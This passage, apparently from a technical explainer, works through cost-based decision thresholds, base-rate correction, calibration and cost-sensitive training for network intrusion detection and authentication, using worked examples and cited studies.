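F is the extra cost of a false alarm and M is the extra cost of a missed attack, each measured over the cost of the right action in that state. Only their ratio matters, because the defender should respond once the odds of attack reach F/M.

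| Choice | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or call | 5 | 85 | 0.056 |
| Call or block | 25 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Do nothing or block | 30 | 100 | 0.231 |

The earlier rule for answering an alarm, with damage D, response cost R and penalty P, is the same formula with F = R + P and M = D − R. In a lending example from the LMU slides, turning away a good client costs 10 and lending to a defaulter costs 1,000, so the lender should refuse when the probability of default is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent.

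The derivation requires F and M to be positive, which Elkan calls the "reasonableness" conditions. If F is negative and M is positive, responding costs less in both states, so the defender should always respond. If M is negative and F is positive, the defender should never respond. Elkan leaves the case where both are negative to the reader. In that case, responding costs less than not responding for benign addresses and more for attackers, so the inequality reverses and the defender should respond when p is below F/(F + M). Anyone who gets this result should check whether two rows of the table have been swapped.

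With more than two actions, the formula still gives the point where any two of them tie, but a third action may have a lower expected cost at that point, as calling does at 0.231. Comparing the weighted sums for all the actions avoids overlooking the third.

### Actions that are never cheapest

One action *dominates* another if it costs no more in any state and less in at least one. If the defender could also call an outside contractor, at a cost of 8 for a benign address and 20 for an attacking one, calling the administrator at 5 and 15 would dominate it. The defender can cross out the contractor before knowing any probabilities. (Elkan uses the word the other way around, so that the costlier row "dominates" the cheaper one.)

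An action can be useless even if no other action dominates it. Suppose every call costs 16 more than in the original table, so that calling costs 21 for a benign address and 31 for an attacking one. Neither alternative dominates calling, because doing nothing costs 100 during an attack and blocking a benign address costs 30. The expected cost of calling is now 21 + 10p. Doing nothing is cheaper than calling whenever p is below 0.233, and blocking is cheaper whenever p is above 0.225. Every value of p falls in at least one of these ranges, so the defender should never call. At p = 0.23, which falls in both, the expected cost is 23.3 for calling, 23.0 for doing nothing and 23.1 for blocking.

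Suppose a defender chooses at random, doing nothing with probability 0.305 and blocking with probability 0.695. This costs 0.695 × 30 = 20.85 on average if the address is benign and 0.305 × 100 = 30.5 if it is attacking, which is less than calling costs in either case. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) credits Wald and the economist David Pearce with the general result that an action is never best, whatever the probabilities of the states, exactly when some mixture of actions costs less in every state. The result depends on allowing mixtures. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) notes that an action is never best if a single alternative costs less in every state, but that some actions are never best even though no such alternative exists.

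Half of the result is easy to prove. If a mixture costs less than calling in every state, it has a lower expected cost at every p. The mixture's expected cost is an average of its ingredients' expected costs, so at each p at least one ingredient has an expected cost no higher than the mixture's, and therefore lower than that of calling. The defender can choose that ingredient instead of tossing a coin. For the other half, suppose an opponent picks p to make calling look as good as possible. If at each p some alternative has a lower expected cost than calling, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that a single mixture has a lower expected cost than calling at every p.

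Each action can be plotted as a point, with its cost for a benign address on the horizontal axis and its cost for an attacking address on the vertical axis. The mixtures of doing nothing and blocking lie on the straight line from (0, 100) to (30, 0), and calling is worth having only if its point is below that line. At a benign cost of 21, the line has a height of 30, so an attack cost of 31 puts calling just above it. At the original benign cost of 5, the line has a height of about 83, so the attack cost of calling could rise from the 15 in the table to about 83 before calling became useless.

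De Oliveira and Lamba have a similar example about waiting. A firm must bet on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it bets on the right one and 3 otherwise. Waiting may bring information, but it multiplies the payoff by some δ below 1. When δ is 0.7, waiting can earn up to 3.5, and neither immediate bet beats that in both states, since the wrong bet earns only 3. But tossing a coin between the two bets earns 4 on average in either state, so no information could justify waiting unless δ is at least 0.8.

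Their paper also warns against crossing out dominated rows when decisions come in a series. Suppose a chief executive invests 1 in a project and then pulls out, losing 1 whether the project was good or bad. This sequence looks dominated because never investing would have cost nothing in either case, but it makes sense if good news arrived before the investment and bad news after it. For a series of decisions, the comparison should be between whole plans, including the actions each plan specifies in case the news is different.

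### More than two states

With three states, one probability no longer describes the situation. Suppose an address may also be *compromised*, meaning that it belongs to a legitimate customer whose machine an intruder controls. The costs in the new column are, again, illustrative:

| Action | Benign | Attacking | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Call an administrator | 5 | 15 | 10 |
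| Block the address | 30 | 0 | 25 |

The algorithm is the same except that each sum has one more product, and the thresholds become lines. Each posterior is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Doing nothing is cheapest in a small triangle at the benign corner. The edge opposite that corner runs from 5.6 percent attacking to 9.1 percent compromised, with the rest benign at both ends. Blocking is cheapest in a triangle at the attacking corner, whose opposite edge runs from 62.5 percent attacking and 37.5 percent benign to an even split between attacking and compromised. Calling is cheapest everywhere in between, including the compromised corner, so it is now the best action in one of the states.

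A single cutoff on the probability of attack would choose the wrong action for one of two addresses that each have a 4 percent chance of attacking. If the first is otherwise certain to be benign, doing nothing is cheaper, with an expected cost of 4.0 against 5.4 for calling. If the second also has a 6 percent chance of being compromised, calling is cheaper, at 5.7 against 7.6 for doing nothing.

*Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) gives the general equation for the border between two actions, where their expected costs are equal. Expected costs are linear in the probabilities, so the border is flat. It is a point for two states, a line for three and a plane for four. The region where an action is cheapest is also *convex*, meaning that if the action is cheapest at two posteriors, it is cheapest at every weighted average of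 them. Averaging two posteriors averages each action's expected cost in the same way, so an action that costs no more than its rivals at both posteriors costs no more at any average of them. For example, if a defender has two estimates of the probabilities and both lead to a call, any average of the two also leads to a call.

O'Brien and colleagues show that adding a constant to one action's row in the cost table shifts that action's borders without tilting them. In the two-state example, adding 3 to the cost of each call narrows its range from 0.056–0.625 to 0.089–0.55.

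When the actions are the classes themselves, a shortcut is to multiply each class's probability by a weight and choose the class with the largest result. This is equivalent to using a cost table in which every mistake about a given true class has the same cost. The shortcut therefore can't treat mistaking an attacker for a compromised customer as less serious than mistaking an attacker for a benign customer.

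### An alarm is evidence

A detector's alarm changes the probability of attack, p, and the defender's best action depends on the new value. Evidence that raised p from 0.30 to 0.60 would change the more likely label from benign to attacking, but the defender should call at either probability. Evidence that raised p from 0.05 to 0.06 would leave the label unchanged but give calling a lower expected cost than doing nothing.

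Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that an additional opinion has decision value only if it can move the posterior out of the region where the current action is best. To see how often this happens with chest X-rays, they paired an image classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions. They estimated how much the radiologist improved the classifier's probabilities and how much that improvement was worth to a decision. With a threshold of 1/2, the two were positively correlated in all 25 pairings, with an average correlation of 0.48. With a threshold of 1/6, the average correlation was about zero (−0.05). With a threshold of 5/6, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated decision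 value in 97.4 percent.

The radiologists had the same information throughout and only the costs changed, so the experiment shows how much the usefulness of information can depend on costs. It doesn't estimate what radiologists contribute in a hospital, because the researchers chose the thresholds to test the theory. The 5/6 threshold, for instance, treats a false positive as five times as bad as a missed disease.

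The base rate matters as much as the costs. With the running example's detector and the original two-state table, the best responses are:

| Base rate of attack | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 percent | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.7 to 17 percent | call | do nothing |
| 17 to 21 percent | block | do nothing |
| 21 to 88 percent | block | call |
| Above 88 percent | block | block |

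The defender's best response to the same alert from the same detector can be to do nothing, call or block. At the two extremes, the defender can switch the detector off.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this kind of analysis with figures based on real detectors. They drew the problem as a decision tree in which the detector raises an alarm or doesn't, the administrator responds or doesn't, and an intrusion turns out to be present or absent, with a cost at the end of each path. Solving the tree means working backward from the costs, averaging over the possible outcomes at each chance event and keeping the branch with the lower expected cost at each of the administrator's decisions. The tree allows the administrator to ignore an alarm or to respond without one.

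In their notation, α is the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, β is the probability of no alarm when there is one, and p is the base rate. Responding to a false alarm costs 1, missing an intrusion costs C, and correct responses cost nothing. The expected cost per session is

min{Cβp, (1 − α)(1 − p)} + min{C(1 − β)p, α(1 − p)}

The left minimum is for sessions without an alarm, and the right one is for sessions with an alarm. Each lists the cost of ignoring first, then the cost of responding. The whole expression is the sum from the proof above, written out for two observations with the cheapest action already filled in for each.

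In their main example, Ulvila and Gaffney made a missed intrusion 500 times as costly as a false alarm. They used a detector with five settings, modeled on one from Columbia University. The most cautious setting catches 60 percent of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 2 of every 100,000 harmless sessions. The most sensitive catches 72 percent, with 15 false alarms per 100,000. If fewer than 6.7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions, the administrator should ignore every alarm, even at the most cautious setting. If the base rate is above 0.0071, the administrator should respond to every session, even without an alarm, because missing an intrusion costs so much. The formula gives the lower limit as about 0.00002/(500 × 0.60) and the upper limit as about 1/(1 + 500 × 0.28).

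The simulated traffic in the 1998 DARPA evaluation had 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 sessions in one day, a base rate of 6.5 in 100,000. Ulvila and Gaffney found that at this rate the administrator should use the detector's most sensitive setting and respond to its alarms, for an expected cost of 0.009 per session. Ignoring everything would cost 0.033, and responding to everything would cost almost 1. Over the day, the detector would catch about 31 of the intrusions, miss 12, and raise about 99 false alarms, so only 24 percent of its alarms would be correct. Responding to an alarm is still correct because, with these costs, it has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of an intrusion is above 1/501, or 0.2 percent.

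This conclusion doesn't require a precise base rate. Intrusions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer before the administrator should ignore alarms, or about 100 times more common before the administrator should respond even without an alarm. The conclusion depends more on the assumed cost ratio. Doubling the ratio to 1,000 halves the upper limit, to 0.0036. The model also assumes that a response to a detected intrusion is immediate and completely effective, which overstates the detector's value.

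Treating alarms as evidence also shows how to combine them. Ulvila and Gaffney added an equally good second detector whose errors were independent of the first's. At the DARPA base rate, the best plan was to respond to an alarm from either detector, which lowered the expected cost from 0.009 to below 0.003. When intrusions were rarer than 2.5 in 10 million, the best plan was to respond only if both detectors raised an alarm. Even a second detector that performed worse than the first at every setting lowered the expected cost to about 0.005. All of these reductions depend on the detectors making errors independently. Two detectors that look for the same signs will tend to miss the same attacks, so the second alarm adds much less than the calculation assumes.

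## Where the probabilities come from and what errors in them cost

The running example assumed that 5 percent of addresses are attacking and that the detector raises an alert for 80 percent of attackers and 10 percent of benign addresses. A real defender has to estimate these probabilities from past traffic or train a classifier that outputs a posterior directly, and either method can give wrong values. With the defender's cost table, an error changes the decision only if it moves the posterior across one of the two thresholds, 0.056 or 0.625.

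### Moving a posterior to a new base rate

Attacks are rare, so engineers often train a classifier on data with extra attacks in it. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks. A classifier that learned the detector's behavior perfectly would give a probability of attack of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 after an alert and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18 without one. These probabilities are correct for the training data, but a defender who relied on them on the company's server would block every address with an alert and call about all the others. This would cost an average of 7.28 per address, compared with 5.00 for ignoring every address.

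Elkan proved a formula that fixes this. Let b be the base rate in the training data, p the posterior that is correct there, and b′ the base rate where the classifier will work. The corrected posterior is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

With b = 0.5 and b′ = 0.05, the formula turns 0.89 into 0.30 and 0.18 into 0.01, which are the posteriors from the first worked example. It is easier to see why the formula works with odds. An observation multiplies the odds of an attack by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is during an attack than otherwise. This ratio is the same in both populations, so we can correct the posterior odds by dividing by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones. The odds of 8 to 1 after an alert then become 8 to 19.

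For more than two states, the rule multiplies each posterior by the ratio of that state's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives this version. In the earlier three-state table, calling had the lowest expected cost for an address that is benign with probability 0.90, attacking with 0.04 and compromised with 0.06. If those posteriors assumed base rates of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but the true base rates are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, the corrected posteriors are about 0.948, 0.040 and 0.012. Doing nothing now has an expected cost of 4.8 and calling 5.5, so the defender should do nothing.

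The correction assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, and that attacks and benign traffic each look the way they did in training. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that this assumption is reasonable for many diagnoses, because the disease produces the symptoms and only its prevalence varies between clinics. The assumption is less reasonable in security, where attackers can change their methods.

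The correction formula also assumes that the original posterior was right. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that, for models trained on data with part of the common class removed, the formula is exact if the model is perfect but doesn't account for errors in an imperfect one. The correction can even make the error larger. If an overconfident classifier gives 0.97 after an alert instead of 0.89, the corrected posterior is 0.63 instead of 0.30, and the defender blocks instead of calling.

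### Counting the base rate twice

A posterior already includes the base rate, so a threshold for the posterior should depend only on costs. It is easy to put the base rate into both. Youssef (2025), in *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions*, describes a detector that raises an alert when the posterior probability of an incident is above

T = F(1 − ρ) / (F(1 − ρ) + Mρ)

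where F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed attack and ρ the base rate. In the preprint's example, a false alarm takes one minute of an analyst's time, a missed attack causes ten minutes of downtime, and 1 percent of events are incidents. The formula gives 0.99/1.09, or about 0.91.

The correct threshold is F / (F + M) = 1/11, or about 0.09. At a posterior of 0.5, ignoring the event loses 5 minutes on average and raising an alert loses half a minute, but a detector with the 0.91 threshold would not raise one.

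The base rate does belong in a threshold for the likelihood ratio, because the likelihood ratio doesn't include it. An alert is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is at least F(1 − ρ) / (Mρ) = 0.99/0.1 = 9.9. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so a likelihood ratio of 9.9 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11. A likelihood ratio threshold of 9.9 is therefore equivalent to a posterior threshold of 1/11. The figure of 0.91 comes from converting odds of 9.9 to 1 into a probability, as if the prior odds were even. Applying that threshold to a real posterior would require a likelihood ratio of about 980, which is 99 times as large as necessary.

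Youssef describes the choice of 0.91 as accepting a few more false positives to reduce the risk of missing serious incidents. Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases that risk. In the running example, the same mistake would raise the threshold for calling from 0.056 to 0.53. The defender would then ignore an alert with a posterior of 0.30, at an expected cost of 29.63 instead of 7.96.

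In August 2026, after an audit found four descriptions that the released code doesn't support, Youssef added a correction note but didn't withdraw 0.91. The code computes a different anomaly score from the one described in the text, and the detection delays given in milliseconds are counts of records. The test streams pool and interleave records from several captures, so the reported operating points depend on how the streams were assembled. The fourth correction, about the threshold, is confusing because it contrasts a "prior-inclusive Bayes rule" in the code with a "cost-only rule" in the text, although the formula printed in the text includes the prior.

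### An experiment from 2008

Mitrokotsa and colleagues, whose paper suggested the defender's three actions, also tested whether using costs helps when the probabilities come from real classifiers. They used the KDD 1999 data, a public set of network connections prepared for a contest, and the contest's cost table. The attack classes include "user to root", in which someone with an ordinary account gains full control of a machine, and "remote to local", in which an outsider gains access to one.

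| Label chosen | Normal | Probe | Denial of service | User to root | Remote to local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Probe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Denial of service | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| User to root | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remote to local | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

They trained four models: a neural network, a linear model (the same network without its hidden layer), a Gaussian mixture, and naive Bayes. The Gaussian mixture described each class as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, while naive Bayes used a single cluster per class and treated the features as independent. Each model labeled the test connections twice, first by choosing the most probable class and then by minimizing expected cost. The full test set had 311,029 connections, including attacks of 17 types absent from the training data. A second test set left those types out.

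| Model | Known attacks, most probable class | Known attacks, lowest expected cost | All attacks, most probable class | All attacks, lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0736 | 0.0739 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Linear | 0.0761 | 0.0740 | 0.247 | 0.245 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.0845 | 0.0710 | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.220 | 0.378 | 0.383 | 0.54 |

On known attacks, using the costs lowered the Gaussian mixture's average cost by 16 percent, and the 99 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The linear model improved less, and its intervals do overlap. The neural network's cost barely changed, and naive Bayes did much worse.

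Mitrokotsa and colleagues attribute the naive Bayes result to the model's assumption that the features are independent, which is surely part of the explanation. Elkan notes that naive Bayes probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, because the model counts related clues as separate evidence. But extreme probabilities alone would have left the cost unchanged, because with this cost table, expected cost can favor a label other than the most probable class only when that class has a probability below 2/3. The average cost rose from 0.220 to 0.378, and no single label change can add more than 4, so at least 11,000 of the 292,300 connections must have changed label. Naive Bayes must therefore also have given many connections middling probabilities that were badly wrong.

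Overconfidence fits the neural network better, and the researchers first offer it as a possible reason. In their discussion section they doubt it, because in another test the network did respond when they raised the cost of a missed attack from 1 to 10 times that of a false alarm. Among known attacks, it caught 82 percent of the "user to root" connections instead of 62 percent, and 30 percent of the "remote to local" ones instead of 16 percent, while false alarms rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. The first gain amounts to only about eight more connections, since the test set had 39 of that type. The researchers suggest instead that the training and test data differ so much that a model's ability to generalize matters more than the right cost table.

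The data support that suggestion. The unfamiliar attacks made up 6 percent of the full test set but accounted for about 70 percent of the neural network's total cost. Base rates had also shifted. "Remote to local" attacks, which have the highest cost when missed, were 0.23 percent of the training data and 2.05 percent of the known-attack test set. If nothing else had changed, a posterior of 5 percent for such an attack should have been about 33 percent, but nobody applied the correction. Assigning a cost of 4 to missing these attacks shifts decisions in the same direction as a higher base rate would, so some of the Gaussian mixture's gain may come from compensating for the wrong prior.

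About 80 percent of the connections are attacks, most of them floods of traffic. This is a far higher share than in the DARPA traffic that Ulvila and Gaffney analyzed, so we can learn little about any working network from the average costs. The experiment is still a useful historical example of how the cost formula can make decisions worse when the probabilities are bad.

### When a forecast is good enough to act on

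Forecasts are *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 30 percent of the addresses given a 30 percent probability of attacking are in fact attacking. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the classical result that someone minimizing expected cost can't do better by first adjusting a perfectly calibrated forecast. The same check applies to a language model's confidence in its own answers.

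Calibration is not the same as accuracy, a distinction that the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) illustrate with a forecaster who always gives the base rate. On the company's server, that forecaster would give every address a 5 percent chance of attacking. The forecast is perfectly calibrated and tells the defender nothing about which addresses to worry about. Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful forecast. Four forecasters for the running example bear this out:

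| Forecast after an alert | Forecast without an alert | Calibrated? | Actions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | always do nothing | 5.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | call, do nothing | 2.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | no | call, do nothing | 2.08 |
| 0.89 | 0.18 | no | block, call | 7.28 |

The third forecaster overstates the risk in both cases, but never by enough to cross a threshold, so its errors add no cost. The fourth, the classifier trained on the balanced set, makes errors that cost more than having no detector.

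The last column is itself a way to score forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the truth is known, and it is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting p. Ferrer and Ramos explain how to build one from any cost table: the penalty is the cost of the Bayes action for the stated forecast, in the state that turns out to be true. For the defender's table, the penalties are:

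| Forecast probability of attack | Penalty if benign | Penalty if attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.056 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.056 to 0.625 | 5 | 15 |
| Above 0.625 | 30 | 0 |

If the true probability is 0.3, the expected penalty is 8 for an honest forecast, 30 for a forecast of 0.02, and 21 for a forecast of 0.9. The rule is proper because a forecast affects the penalty only through the action it leads to, and the honest forecast leads to the action with the lowest expected cost.

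It is not *strictly* proper, since any forecast between 0.056 and 0.625 gets the same score, 8. That is a strength while the cost table stays fixed, but if the table might change, it is a weakness, because two forecasters with equal scores today could have very different scores under new costs. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Like the Brier score, it averages over many cost tables, so it rewards the exact probability.

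Machine learning papers often report a calibration error alongside accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos object that readers then can't choose between a system with better calibration and one with fewer errors, whereas a proper score lets them compare the two with one number. They would use calibration measures only to find faults during development. They recommend *calibration loss*, the amount by which recalibrating the forecasts improves the score. For the fourth forecaster it is 7.28 − 2.08 = 5.20, so about 71% of the cost comes from a fault that base-rate correction would remove. For the forecaster who always gives 0.05 it is zero, so only a better detector would reduce the cost.

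If only the thresholds matter, a forecast may not need to be calibrated everywhere. Flores and colleagues suggest that, for a threshold c, it is enough if the fraction of cases that are attacks is more than c among forecasts above c and less than c among forecasts below it. This condition is slightly too weak. Suppose the choice is between doing nothing and blocking, with a threshold of 0.23, and half of the forecasts above it are 0.3 and half are 0.9. If attacks make up 10 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second, the average is 50 percent and the condition holds, but the defender should not block the first group. The condition only ensures that blocking every case above the threshold is better than blocking none of them.

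Their other suggestion, to require calibration across a band of forecasts when the base rate is uncertain, is more useful. Suppose the defender's classifier assumes a base rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could be between 1 and 10 percent. After correcting for the true rate, the threshold for calling corresponds to an original forecast between 0.027 and 0.235, so those are the forecasts that need to be calibrated for this decision.

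### Calibration for a limited set of actions

Full calibration is much harder to check when there are many classes. A forecast for seven skin conditions is a list of seven probabilities, and full calibration means that among patients with the same list, the conditions occur in exactly those proportions. Few patients share a list, so checking this takes a lot of data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, point out that the amount needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

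Their alternative, *decision calibration*, is defined for a set of cost tables representing the people who will use the forecasts. Each table has a rule that chooses its Bayes action. Forecasts are decision calibrated for the set if, for every table and every one of these rules with the same list of actions, the average cost computed from the forecasts equals the average actual cost.

Anyone whose cost table is in the set can therefore choose the Bayes action for their own table and incur no more cost, on average, than if they followed the rule for any other table in the set. They can also work out in advance what their decisions will cost, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some patients.

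Limiting the number of actions makes the condition practical. Suppose the defender makes a call about each of 200 addresses, whose forecast probabilities of attack average 0.20. Expected cost is linear in the probability, so the average expected cost is 5 + 10 × 0.20 = 7 per call. If 40 of the 200 addresses are attacking, the actual average is also 7, even if many individual forecasts were too high or too low. The computed average costs per address of ignoring the whole group (20) and blocking it (24) are also correct. With K actions, a cost table divides the forecasts into at most K groups with flat borders, and only the group averages have to be correct.

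Zhao and colleagues turn this into a method for correcting forecasts. Their algorithm searches for the division into K groups in which the average forecasts are furthest from the observed frequencies. It shifts every forecast by the average error of its group and searches again, until no division has an error above a chosen tolerance ε. The number of rounds grows no faster than K/ε², and the amount of data needed is polynomial in the numbers of actions and classes. Apart from sampling error, the corrections don't increase the squared error of the forecasts.

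They tested the method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a neural network with about 90 percent accuracy. With a cost table for treating or not treating, the true cost was generally much higher than the network's probabilities implied. After recalibration the two almost matched. They also drew 500 random cost tables with three actions each. Recalibration narrowed the gap between computed and actual cost more than a standard method did, but lowered the actual cost only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, they used up to 1,000 categories, and the benefit shrank as the number grew. The results therefore support the method more as a way to know what decisions will cost than as a way to improve them. Its guarantees also apply to averages over a population, so a hospital can't promise them to an individual patient. Always forecasting the base rates satisfies the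 definition too, so the forecasts still have to be informative.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) examines when it is safe to act on such forecasts. It considers a cautious person who knows only that the forecasts have passed certain calibration tests, and who guards against the worst case consistent with that knowledge. That person should generally hedge. But if the forecasts pass the m tests of decision calibration for a problem with m actions, the cautious choice is the Bayes action. The result assumes a finite list of actions and costs that are linear in the quantity being forecast.

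When costs aren't linear in the outcome, one remedy is to describe the outcome with a longer list of features in which they are linear. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that even checking decision calibration then takes more data the longer the list is. The data needed no longer grows with the list if people choose "smoothly", taking actions with lower expected cost more often but not always, so that a tiny change in a forecast can't switch them entirely from one action to another.

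Miscalibration is difficult to measure even with two classes. One measure, *calibration decision loss*, is the most that anyone could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting, over all cost tables on a common scale. According to the survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it bounds the regret of everyone who trusts the forecasts, but estimating it takes a lot of data. A smoother measure is easier to work with, but an error of ε limits regret only to the order of √ε, and only for people who randomize or otherwise respond gradually. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* counts only adjustments from a restricted family, such as simple recalibration curves, so the amount of data needed depends on how complex the family is.

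### Training for the decision itself

This approach estimates the probabilities without using the costs, then applies the cost table. The alternative is to put the costs into training. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false positive, an engineer can penalize the model 99 times as heavily for errors on pneumonia cases.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small images. They trained each model with and without the weights, adjusted the unweighted model's predictions afterward, and judged both by the weighted objective. The unweighted model did better in both applications. On the X-rays, it was ahead at every stage of training in every run.

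Their explanation is that training a classifier involves both learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to output, and the weights give the right incentive for choosing but a poor one for learning. With a 99-to-1 weight and the usual logarithmic loss, the best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10 percent risk and 0.99 for a patient with a 50 percent risk. Patients with very different risks end up near the top of the scale, so distinguishing them reduces the loss only slightly. The weighting has the same effect on an ideal output as a change of base rate, so it can be reversed, but reversing it doesn't recover distinctions the model never learned.

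Elkan had given similar advice in 2001, recommending training on the data as they are and then computing decisions from the probabilities. He also showed that people who would rather change the data can make a learner with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were t by multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t). For a choice between doing nothing and blocking, t is 0.231, so the defender would keep 30 percent of the benign examples. But he argued that such rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and on how decision trees grow.

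The case for putting costs into training is stronger when a model doesn't produce good probabilities. One such model is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin and outputs a score. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2010) argue in *Risk minimization, probability elicitation, and cost-sensitive SVMs* that recalibrating the score can't help much. Recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it offers the same trade-offs between false alarms and misses as moving the cutoff. When the classes overlap, the best boundary for unequal costs may run in a different direction, which moving the cutoff can't produce. They built the costs into the training objective and reported better results than earlier cost-sensitive support vector machines.

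This disagrees with Autor and colleagues less than it seems to, because the effect of weighting depends on how flexible the model is. Weighting interferes with a flexible network, which can learn good probabilities across the whole range. It helps a model with a straight boundary, which can't be right everywhere, by specifying where accuracy matters.

The same reasoning applies when a posterior is too complicated to calculate exactly. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, use the example of a nuclear reactor with noisy temperature readings. The exact posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one above the meltdown point. Standard methods replace it with a single bell curve that fits the large peak and misses the small one, so the operator leaves the reactor running. Morais and Pillow modify one of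 these methods, expectation propagation, which builds the approximation as a product of simple factors, one for each observation, and refines them in turn. They add one more factor for the costs. The resulting curve fits the posterior poorly but puts enough probability above the meltdown point for the operator to shut the reactor down. An earlier cost-aware method failed in this example. In their classification tests, the gains were modest.

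In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) calls an approximate posterior adequate, to within a tolerance ε, if the action it recommends has an expected cost under the exact posterior at most ε above that of the best action. In the running example, an approximate posterior that leads the defender to call is adequate with ε = 0 if the exact probability of attack is between 0.056 and 0.625, and with ε = 1 if it is between 0.044 and 0.65. Plummer measures the decision's margin of safety by how much information it would take to push an approximation out of the adequate region.

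Any model fitted to one cost table may choose badly when the costs change. If the company hires more staff and a call becomes cheaper, a defender with a calibrated posterior only has to edit one row of the table, while one with a cost-trained model has to retrain the model or hope that it learned enough about cases near the new threshold. Training for the decision makes sense when the costs are settled and the model is too limited to get all the probabilities right. Otherwise it is better to estimate probabilities first.

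### When there are no attacks to learn from

The classifier discussed so far had examples of attacks, but a system that checks identities usually has plenty of data from legitimate users and none from impostors. *Statistical Decision Making for Authentication and Intrusion Detection* (Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa, 2009) proposes acting on a pessimistic estimate of the probability of attack, calculated without any attack data.

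Let q(x) be the probability that the real user would produce the observation x, and w(x) the probability that an adversary would. If both were known, Bayes' theorem would give

P(user | x) = q(x)P(user) / (q(x)P(user) + w(x)(1 − P(user)))

The problematic term in the formula is w(x). The standard remedy is to build a *world model* by collecting data from many other people, treating each as a possible adversary, and replacing w(x) with the average ξ(x) over all of them. The new step is to give each possible adversary extra weight in proportion to how well it explains the observation x, and to use the reweighted average ξ′(x) in place of ξ(x).

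Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of adversary. One would produce the observed behavior with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5, so the world model gives ξ(x) = 0.30. Suppose also that the real user would produce it with probability 0.4, and that a user and an adversary are equally likely beforehand. The probability of an adversary is then 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Reweighting the two kinds by how likely each was to produce the behavior gives them weights of 1/6 and 5/6. This raises the average to 0.43 and the probability of an adversary to 0.52, so the more likely label changes from user to adversary.

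Reweighting can never lower the estimate. The new average is the mean of w(x)² divided by the mean of w(x), and the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so ξ′(x) ≥ ξ(x). Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa therefore call the result an upper bound on the probability of attack. They also call it subjective. It bounds only the estimate of someone who believes the world model, and the true probability can be higher. If the adversary in the example were of the second kind, the true probability would be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is above the bound of 0.52.

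The method uses the same observation twice, once to choose the adversary and once to judge the case. This would be an error in an ordinary posterior, but here it causes the method's pessimism. Another version, tried in order to reduce the pessimism, gives the observation only half its weight when choosing the adversary.

They tested the idea on door records from two buildings of TNO, a Dutch research organization. The records covered 882 people and 55 card readers over three and a half months. The researchers counted each person's entries by door and hour of the day, which gave 1,320 categories. In each of 10 runs, they built the world model from two thirds of the people. They then picked someone from the remaining third and learned that person's habits from half of their records. The next record was equally likely to come from the same person or from somebody else, and the program had to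 identify which. They repeated this test 1,000 times per run.

Both pessimistic versions made fewer errors than the world model in every run, although the fully pessimistic one made only slightly fewer in two runs. The two pessimistic versions were indistinguishable on total errors, but the half-weight version did better in simulations with longer series of observations. The three differed more in the kinds of error they made than in the total. For every missed impostor, the world model made about 0.2 false alarms, the half-weight version about 0.9, and the fully pessimistic version about 2.5.

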